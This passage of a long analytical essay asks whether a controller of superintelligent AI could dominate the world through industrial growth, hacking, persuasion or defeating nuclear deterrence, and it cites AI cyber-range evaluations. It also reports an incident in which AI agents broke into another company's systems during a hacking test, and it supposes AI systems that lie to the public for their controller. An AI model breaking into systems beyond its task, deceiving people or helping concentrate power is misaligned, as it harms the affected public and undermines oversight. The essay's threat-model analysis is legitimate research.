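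Narayanan sorts tasks by what limits human performance at them. In chess the limit is computation, so machines win easily. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, and thinking harder can't replace every trial. He believes most tasks are unlike chess. War includes both kinds of task. Guiding thousands of drones at once depends largely on fast computation. Predicting whether a rival government will surrender is closer to forecasting elections, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI won't forecast elections much better than trained teams of people with simple tools.

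*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a similar point about rulers. Donald Trump's power comes from the authority of the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and doesn't depend on out-thinking everyone else. A controller would at first depend on cooperation too, because even brilliant orders achieve nothing if nobody carries them out. But it would need fewer people to cooperate as machines took over their work.

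Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology is less reassuring about a controller than about the economy in general. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they reject the assumption that anyone could command one. Their point about external limits might hold even if superintelligence is possible. But many of those limits arise because millions of firms and customers make separate choices, whereas a government could order its armed forces and contractors to adopt a system, and a superintelligence could help them do it.

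In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also objects that although AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. An AI system might work out how to reorganise a factory, whereas electricity could only power one, so AI could remove some of the delays that slowed earlier technologies.

### What firms had gained by 2026

AI adoption can look high or low depending on how it is measured. By Narayanan's figures, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He calculates that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. This implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI, but those hours were too few to raise total output much.

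More recent evidence also shows adoption moving faster than results. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI, in answer to the same survey question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, reaching half of firms would take more than four years. The survey counts firms, so a company where a few people use a chatbot can count the same as one that has automated half its work.

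McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion reported expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, the earnings question doesn't measure the size of the effect, and rising spending on AI could hide some of the benefit.

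Software provides a closer test of the bottleneck argument, because AI is especially good at writing it. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who compared how much coding people did with how much software they released and how often others downloaded it. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

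Amdahl's law gives a possible, rough explanation for that result. If coding became 2.8 times faster and software appeared 1.3 times faster, coding must have been about 36% of the work of releasing software. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This calculation treats more coding activity as faster coding, although some of the extra code may have been useless. Better AI could also take over more of the testing and planning, which would shrink the share of the work that limits releases.

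These results are good evidence that current AI doesn't quickly transform the organisations that buy it. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could do every job in a software company. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. An employer needs less time to make use of a competent new colleague than to reorganise a factory around a new machine.

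### How electricity changed armies

Military organisations have also been slow to make full use of general-purpose technologies. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how electricity affected warfare from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect armies through many separate uses, strengthen the industries that supply armies, and have their largest effects only after a long delay.

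Many people once expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1911 an American magazine described a future in which, by 1950, invisible currents would blow up distant ammunition stores. Instead, electricity changed war mainly through searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of ships' guns. It also made mass production possible in factories, and during the Second World War the United States built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

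These changes took decades. Ding and Dafoe traced the introduction of two electrical innovations and found that even the earliest adopters did not use them widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899, but took 15 years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The US Army had trouble keeping electricians because it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills could earn $100.

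The study also explains why a slow technology can favour the leader. In 1914 the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers at Tannenberg. Two military writers attributed the defeat largely to the Russian army's lack of signal communication. The Russians couldn't encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders. Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts that it could no longer get once the war began.

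Ding and Dafoe compared Russia's electrification with its submarines to check whether the country was generally backward. Russia did much better with submarines, which required a small group of specialists rather than a whole industry, and its best boats matched the best foreign ones. A country could therefore copy a weapon without being able to copy the industrial base that gave its rival many other advantages.

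The same might be true of AI. A follower could steal a model's weights in a day and still lack the factories, engineers and procedures to use the model across its armed forces. But the leader would also need time to build these, and might lose its early lead in AI before turning it into military strength. Ding and Dafoe note that electricity is only one case and that AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously.

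### When a few weapons are enough

A controller may not need to transform its whole economy or army. Submarines affected military power soon after the first modern ones appeared around 1900, without first spreading through civilian industry. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years, and most of the economy did not need to adopt nuclear technology. At its height, the project employed about 130,000 people, far less than 1% of American workers.

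The share of firms that use AI is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a determined government could build a particular weapon. The government would be the only customer, and it could give the project the best engineers, scarce materials and first claim on electricity. During the First World War, the American government restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial areas to produce more war materials.

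The amount of production a controller would need depends on what they want to do. Building equipment to find a few dozen submarines would take much less industry than building drones to occupy a continent. Some actions, such as a cyberattack, might need no new factories.

A small project can still face physical bottlenecks. The Manhattan Project had to build huge plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, and had enough for bombs only in 1945. A superintelligence that designed a perfect bomb in 1943 would have had to wait for the material, but it might have shortened the wait by finding a better way to enrich uranium. The project abandoned gas centrifuges, and engineers later developed versions that used a small fraction of the electricity its main enrichment method needed. Intelligence can sometimes replace a slow process with a faster one, but somebody still has to build the equipment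 for it.

### The industrial explosion

Some plans for domination would require production on a scale no country has today. The main argument that a controller could reach that scale relies on an "industrial explosion", a feedback loop in which automated industry builds more automated industry.

Industrial expansion might start with AI directing human workers and their existing machines, as Davidson imagined for Germany in his Forethought essay. This could begin quickly, but the number of workers would limit growth until robots could build more robots. Davidson estimates that soon after AI could do all human work, the stock of physical capital, including factories, machines and infrastructure, would double in about a year.

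Binder reached a similar figure from official statistics. He started with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that show what buildings and equipment each industry uses. From these he calculated the economy's maximum growth rate if machines did all the work using only 2017 production methods. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

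As a simplified example with a single product, suppose $100 of machines can build $80 of new machines in a year, while $10 of the old ones wear out. If the owner puts all the new machines to work, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 1.3 years. If the owner sells half of the new machines to buy consumer goods, the stock grows by 30% a year and doubles in about 2.6 years. Binder's calculation covers hundreds of products at once and finds the mix that lets them all grow together.

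Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Robots would change that if they were cheap enough. Binder notes that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock work.

Binder also answers the bottleneck argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when f is a twentieth. A 20-fold increase would take about 4.3 years if output doubled every year, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. The reply depends on workers being able to move between jobs easily, but retraining a lorry driver to repair chip-making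 machines might take years.

He doesn't think raw materials would stop the process either. Mining is only about 1% of output, so growth would slow only a little even if mining became much more expensive. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

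Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, reports that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But the estimates are for an economy that has never existed. They assume that AI and robots can reliably do every industrial job, including repairs in places designed for people, and that the owners put most of the output into further growth. Binder estimates that output would double every 20 months if the owners reinvested only half.

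### The slow beginning

The annual rate applies after the economy has adjusted to automated production. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services, but few robots or the machine tools needed to build them. Binder modelled the change with a simpler table of 71 sectors and found that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

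Construction times also make a quick start difficult. Chip plants take between 2.5 and 6.5 years to build, and data centres between 1.25 and 5.5 years. The wide range for data centres suggests that much of the time goes on things a determined government could speed up, such as permits and grid connections. But even the fastest chip plant takes more than seven times as long as a four-month lead. For the first two years or more, a controller would have to rely mostly on chips from plants that already exist or are under construction.

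Production can still grow rapidly later even if plants take a long time to build. If chip production doubled every two years and each plant took 2.5 years to build, the plants under construction would need about 1.4 times the capacity of those already running, or about 8.5 times if each took 6.5 years. An economy can double in less time than it takes to build a plant, but only by committing huge resources long before they produce anything.

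This delay matters more for a contest between countries than for Binder's main question of whether the explosion would happen at all. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. But a controller only months ahead of its rivals could lose its entire lead in those years.

Binder points out that if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. A four-month head start would give it only 1.26 times as much. In his modelled build-out, electricity generation doubles only once in the first four years, so a four-month head start would give a country about 6% more electricity on average during that period. A controller that wanted to win through production would therefore need a lead of years, or some way to stop its rivals from starting.

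Binder writes that an automated economy "would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon". That is plausible if the rival has not automated. A country with few people but an automated industrial base could then have more firepower than a much more populous one. Two countries that automate at about the same time would both grow enormously, but neither would necessarily gain much on the other.

### Could one company do it?

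Davidson also considers whether one company could use this process to outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, buying most of the world's AI chips, and then protecting its position through lobbying, lawsuits or sabotage. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

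But it would still have few factories. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy more than half of it before rivals caught up. It would instead have to build capital that could reproduce itself. He assumes that the company has already acquired $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left before it loses its advantage in AI, which he considers generous.

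If the company's $1 trillion in capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in nine months (2⁹ = 512). The company then owns more than everyone else combined, provided the others still have about $400 trillion. If the capital doubles once a year, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion in the same nine months (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68), or about 0.4% of what everyone else has.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
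|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The speed of doubling matters far more than the starting sum. To pass $400 trillion in nine months, a company that starts with $1 trillion needs a doubling time of about 1.04 months, and even one that starts with $10 trillion needs about 1.7 months. The table also assumes that nobody else builds anything, but over 8.6 years, rivals would probably develop similar AI and start their own industrial explosions.

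Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AI can do all human work. In a later note, he found it more plausible once a software intelligence explosion had produced much more capable systems, which might invent machines that reproduce far faster than today's factories. But those systems would have to invent, test and build the first such machines before the nine months of doubling could begin, and Davidson's calculation doesn't include that time.

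The company would also need governments to permit its growth, or at least not intervene. Davidson says a government would have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because the company could turn its industrial capacity into military power. A trillion dollars' worth of factories would be hard to hide, and they would need land, electricity and materials that a government could withhold. Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world.

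## What could be done through computer networks and persuasion alone?

Hacking and persuasion avoid most of the construction that would delay a drone army or a missile shield. The computers to run a hacking model and the networks it would attack already exist, and billions of people carry phones that a persuasive system could use to talk to them. A controller only a few months ahead would therefore have good reason to try hacking and persuasion first.

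### What tests of hacking show

AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the 32-step attack on which Chinese models have lagged. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

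OpenAI matched Anthropic's April result within weeks. Its GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts in the first results, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's May figures.

In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another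 test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

The designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own product. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but Astra still failed most of the challenges.

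The latest results come from Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range has stronger security than the 32-step one and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had not expected any public model to complete the range in 2026.

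GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a controller could attack 10,000 similar networks for about $1.7 million. Real targets would probably cost more to attack, but even a hundred times as much, about $170 million, would be a small sum for a government.

### What the simulations leave out

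In the 32-step range, the attacker starts with network access, nobody is watching, and alarms have no consequences. In a real attack, a single alarm could lead a security team to shut the intruder out. If each of the 32 steps independently had a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the attacker would complete the whole attack unnoticed only about a fifth of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems to respond to an attack. Help Net Security adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and that one important protective feature was off. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added in Infosecurity Magazine's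 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The tests also understate the models' abilities in other ways. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger computing budget or a human expert directing the model might improve them, and Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public from using these models for attacks, so the results may not apply to ordinary criminals, but a controller could switch the safeguards off too.

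Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less impressive. In November 2026 an attack disrupted some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though investigators had not finished. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, benefit and pension payments continued as normal. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says the attacks exploited known kinds of weakness, and that the attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently but had no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

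### Would defenders keep up?

Although an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to close them all, defenders can search their own systems first, with full access and no need to hide. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to look for errors in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

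Defenders can also automate repairs. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws (77%, up from 37% in the previous year's round) and fixed 43. That left 27 unfixed, and one may be enough for an attacker.

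Those remaining flaws matter more if the attacker has a better model. Two copies of the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can remove most of what the attacker would have used. A more capable model will find some that the defender's model missed. As a rough estimate from Irregular's results, Astra could still have succeeded on at least 52 of the 226 challenges (86 − 34) even if defenders had used GPT-5.6 Sol to prevent every attack it could find. Astra also succeeded every time on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI released the two models only about two months apart, so hacking may be one of the areas where a lead of months gives a large advantage, although nobody was defending the Zero Energy network.

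Attackers can still exploit a known flaw until somebody installs the repair. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, fears that AI will reveal more weaknesses than organisations have the staff to handle. In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he predicts a painful period for those who cannot use AI in their defence, followed by much better security overall. If he is right, a controller would have its best opportunity during that period. LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, plans a national defence in which AI agents respond at machine speed, but the plan is so far only a blueprint.

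Owners who can't repair a system quickly enough can protect it by disconnecting it from the internet. An attacker then can't reach it directly, though people and software updates may still carry an attack inside. Armed forces already isolate some of their most important systems, including those that control nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack could disconnect more systems, but this would make them less convenient and efficient. Disconnecting a modern economy's banks, ports and hospitals for long would cause much of the damage that an attacker intended.

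Breaking into a network is also much easier than ruling the people who use it. A successful attack might cut off electricity or payments until engineers restored them. That would be powerful blackmail and could prepare the way for an invasion. But to make a country obey, the controller would have to keep repeating the damage or threaten worse, while the victims repaired their systems and looked for ways to retaliate. AISI's tests provide no evidence that hacking alone would end resistance.

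According to Diario TI, Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will have the abilities shown on Zero Energy. That would be roughly 4 to 16 months after Astra's release. From then on, any state with enough chips could use such a model to defend itself or attack others.

### Could hacking lengthen the lead?

A controller with the best hacking model could use it against rival AI developers. Kokotajlo expected a leader to use its head start for this kind of sabotage. If the sabotage worked, rivals would no longer catch up in the usual few months.

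An accident in 2026 gives some idea of how long an attack might delay a rival. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Although nobody had attacked OpenAI, it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved its security, and held back a larger training run until 28 August. A company that found an intruder in its own training systems would probably also stop to investigate, and might not trust the models it was training.

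If an attack stopped a rival's progress for two weeks, a four-month lead would grow to four and a half months. To double the lead, the controller would have to stop the rival for four months or halve its speed for eight. A smaller gain could still be valuable at the right moment. On the 1/(T−t) curve, a leader one month from T would be five times as capable as its follower with a four-month lead, and seven times as capable with a six-month lead.

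Long delays to a rival's AI research would be hard to cause through networks alone. Developers can keep spare copies of their models and data, so deleting them might set the work back only days. Damage to chips or power equipment would last longer, because replacements take time to build. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that probably destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. AI research may be more vulnerable to delay, since a few months could decide the race, but a rival would also expect sabotage, which Iran did not.

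The controller would have to slow every serious rival at about the same time. In 2026 that would have meant several American companies as well as the Chinese ones. An attack on an American company would be a crime that the US government could punish, and an attack on a Chinese one might bring retaliation against the controller's own data centres. Each attack could also reduce the controller's advantage, because a victim who works out how the intruder got in can close that route and warn others.

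A controller who wanted to save a newly found flaw for later use would have to leave it unfixed in software that its own citizens and companies use. When Astra found two unknown flaws during testing, OpenAI instead began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Public fixes protect the leader's rivals as well as its customers.

Automation would also help the followers defend themselves. A follower whose AI did most of its research could cut itself off from outsiders, much as Kokotajlo expected the leader to do. It would be most exposed shortly before that point, when it still depended on human staff and outside software but the leader already had a far better hacking model. A controller who attacked then might gain weeks or months in which to build an even better hacking model. This would become a lasting monopoly only if each attack delayed the followers long enough for the next one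 to succeed.

### From winning an argument to moving a population

The evidence that AI can persuade people has also grown stronger. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more for a controller's prospects, because donors have to give something up, which people may not have to do when they agree with an argument.

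Most people may still have refused a system that was three times as effective as canvassers. If canvassers persuaded a hypothetical 5% of the people they approached, the system would persuade 15%. That would be far too little to make a country surrender, but it could be enough to decide a close election. A party that is losing by 52% to 48% needs to win over only slightly more than 2% of all voters.

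AI could also hold many conversations at once. If a controller ran a million copies and each conversation took ten minutes, they could talk to 50 million people in about eight hours. But those people would have to be willing to listen, and faster computers wouldn't make them think faster. Many politically important decisions also happen slowly or on fixed dates, and faster computers can't bring an election forward.

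Unlike a donor, who can act alone and gives the same amount whatever other people do, a soldier asked to change sides needs to believe that enough others will do the same. If he refuses an order and the rest of his unit obeys, he may go to prison. A persuasive system might help create that belief by talking to all the soldiers, but it would have to do so without officers noticing, and the soldiers would have to trust messages that might be an enemy trick.

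A controller might do better by trying to persuade a few ministers, generals or engineers. Long, personal conversations could be more effective than a brief appeal, and hacking could reveal what each person wants or fears. But a general who changes sides still needs subordinates to carry out his orders. The results on debates and donations are also weak evidence about how people would respond when their training, colleagues and loyalties all give them reasons to refuse.

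Rival persuaders would weaken the controller's advantage further. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with humans, but a controller would often be arguing against slightly older AI. If both sides can reach the same audience, a system a few months ahead may have only a small edge. The edge could be much larger where the controller also decides what people can read and hear, which is easier in its own country than in a rival's.

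Distrust of AI can protect people only if they know or suspect that they are talking to one. AISI published a benchmark in June 2026 that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AIs when users ask, but an aligned system in the sense used here would lie if its controller wanted it to. People who learn to suspect every stranger online may also stop believing honest officials and journalists. That might be enough for a controller who wanted only to divide a rival's public, but it would leave the rival's government and army in place.

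## Would nuclear deterrence still restrain the leader?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. A controller might cripple such a country's networks and turn part of its public against its government, but the government could still destroy the controller's cities in retaliation. To dominate that country completely, the controller would need a way to remove that threat.

### Why a weak country can hold off a strong one

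A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two countries both have one, neither can save itself by striking first. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined how AI might change this. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they argued that as long as nuclear-armed states can still retaliate, even a rival with far better technology can't fully impose its will on them.

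In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon says nuclear weapons turned conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Previously, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the side with more soldiers and factories had the advantage. A nuclear-armed country can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield, so the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States, but Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

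A superintelligence could give its controller better drones, factories and plans, which would help in a contest of military strength. But a nuclear standoff is a contest over how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept. To escape it, the controller would have to make the rival unable to threaten nuclear retaliation.

### What a disarming attack must achieve

Strategists call an attack that destroys an enemy's entire nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". Nuclear powers build their forces to make one fail. The United States keeps weapons in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China also have missile launchers on large lorries that move from one hiding place to another, while Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker who wanted to be safe from retaliation would have to combine three tasks:

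- destroy the weapons, which means hitting every silo and finding every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same moment;
- disable the command networks that would carry the order to retaliate;
- intercept whatever the victim still manages to launch.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that the attacker must prevent the victim from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to use nuclear weapons, and in the past such an attack would have killed tens of millions of people through fallout alone. Pimpale cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how accurate missiles have become. He argues that missiles accurate to within a few metres could destroy silos with small warheads, killing tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and that leaders might therefore be less reluctant to attack.

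### Twelve submarines

Suppose a rival has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would then have only a 54% chance of destroying all 12 (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). To raise that to 99%, it would need about a 99.92% chance of destroying each submarine, or one failure in about 1,200 attempts. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so one survivor would probably deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory.

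This calculation assumes that each boat's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the attacker relies on a single new sensor, which has a 95% chance of revealing all 12 boats because they share a design, and that it destroys every boat it finds. Each boat's chance of destruction is still 95%, but the attacker now has a 95% chance of destroying the whole fleet. In the other 5% of cases, all 12 boats survive. A command failure could also affect every boat at once. If a cyberattack had an even chance of blocking launch orders to the entire fleet, the risk of retaliation in the original example would fall from 46% to 23%.

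One breakthrough in detection could therefore weaken a deterrent more than steady progress in hunting individual submarines. But relying on a single method also limits how confident the attacker can be of success. If it is only 95% confident that the sensor works, firing more torpedoes can't raise that confidence to 99%. A rival with several kinds of weapons can also force the attacker to rely on several breakthroughs at once. If separate methods for destroying submarines, mobile launchers and silos each had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all three worked would be only 86%.

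### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another underwater. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects slight wakes on the surface.

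Pimpale proposes finding submarines with large constellations of radar satellites, along with others that use pulses of light to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. He acknowledges that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Most of today's underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. Winter-Levy expects that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. A controller with automated factories might eventually build that many, but an industrial explosion would start slowly, giving rivals years of warning.

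Rivals could use that time to make detection harder. They can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keep their real submarines near home, where their own forces can protect them. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, AI could also guide underwater drones that change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could keep submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal, which enemy ships and underwater drones would have trouble reaching, although satellites could still watch from above.

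Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. That forecast would be much less reassuring if a superintelligence could do 20 years of naval research in two years.

Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. Intelligence agencies probably have more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and China parades some of its launchers in public, which provides pictures for training a recognition system. Faster analysis shrinks the area an attacker has to bomb. A launcher that can travel at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite last saw it, but only within about 80 square kilometres after five minutes.

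The same geometry helps the defender, since a launcher that drives twice as fast can be anywhere in an area four times as large. Lalwani describes other cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads and building decoy vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Most of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. But an attacker with good enough sensors might see through the netting and decoys, and the defender may not know that they no longer work.

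### Severing command

An attacker might not need to destroy every nuclear weapon if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. Counts of the systems in the American nuclear command network range from more than 150 to more than 250, including satellites, radars, aircraft and communications stations. Some countries also have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed to hacking.

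This is the hardest part of deterrence to assess because AI is rapidly getting better at hacking. An attacker that could delay retaliation by a few hours would have more time to hunt for submarines and launchers. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks newly discovered flaws might help an attacker confuse them or slow them down. An attacker could also leave the victim less time to react by firing a missile from a submarine on a low trajectory, which could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

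However, losing contact with the leadership might itself lead to a launch. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly keeps a Soviet system called Perimeter, which passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack has cut off the leadership. An attacker would also have to disable these arrangements.

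Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces. Experiments on persuasion have not come close to showing that an AI could do this. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay otherwise pessimistic about deterrence, predicts that leaders with their own AI advisers would resist arbitrary manipulation.

### Intercepting what survives

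A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect, track and destroy warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. If a submarine with 200 warheads escaped and the defence stopped 95% of them, ten would still get through. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 200, the defence could miss only about one warhead in 20,000, assuming each interception succeeded or failed independently.

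Attacking with missiles has also been cheaper than defending against them. Decoys cost much less than interceptors, and a country that puts interceptors in orbit needs many of them, because most will be over the wrong part of the Earth when a launch occurs. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that defending against a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

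Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this disadvantage. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a defender that tries to match the attacker soon runs out of money. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could afford to outbuild the rival. That would be a hundredfold reduction, whereas Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut military costs by about a factor of ten. In his example, a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

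Even a tenfold cost reduction needs more support than Pimpale gives. He examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too, since much of their price pays for design and testing. For example, an instrument that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

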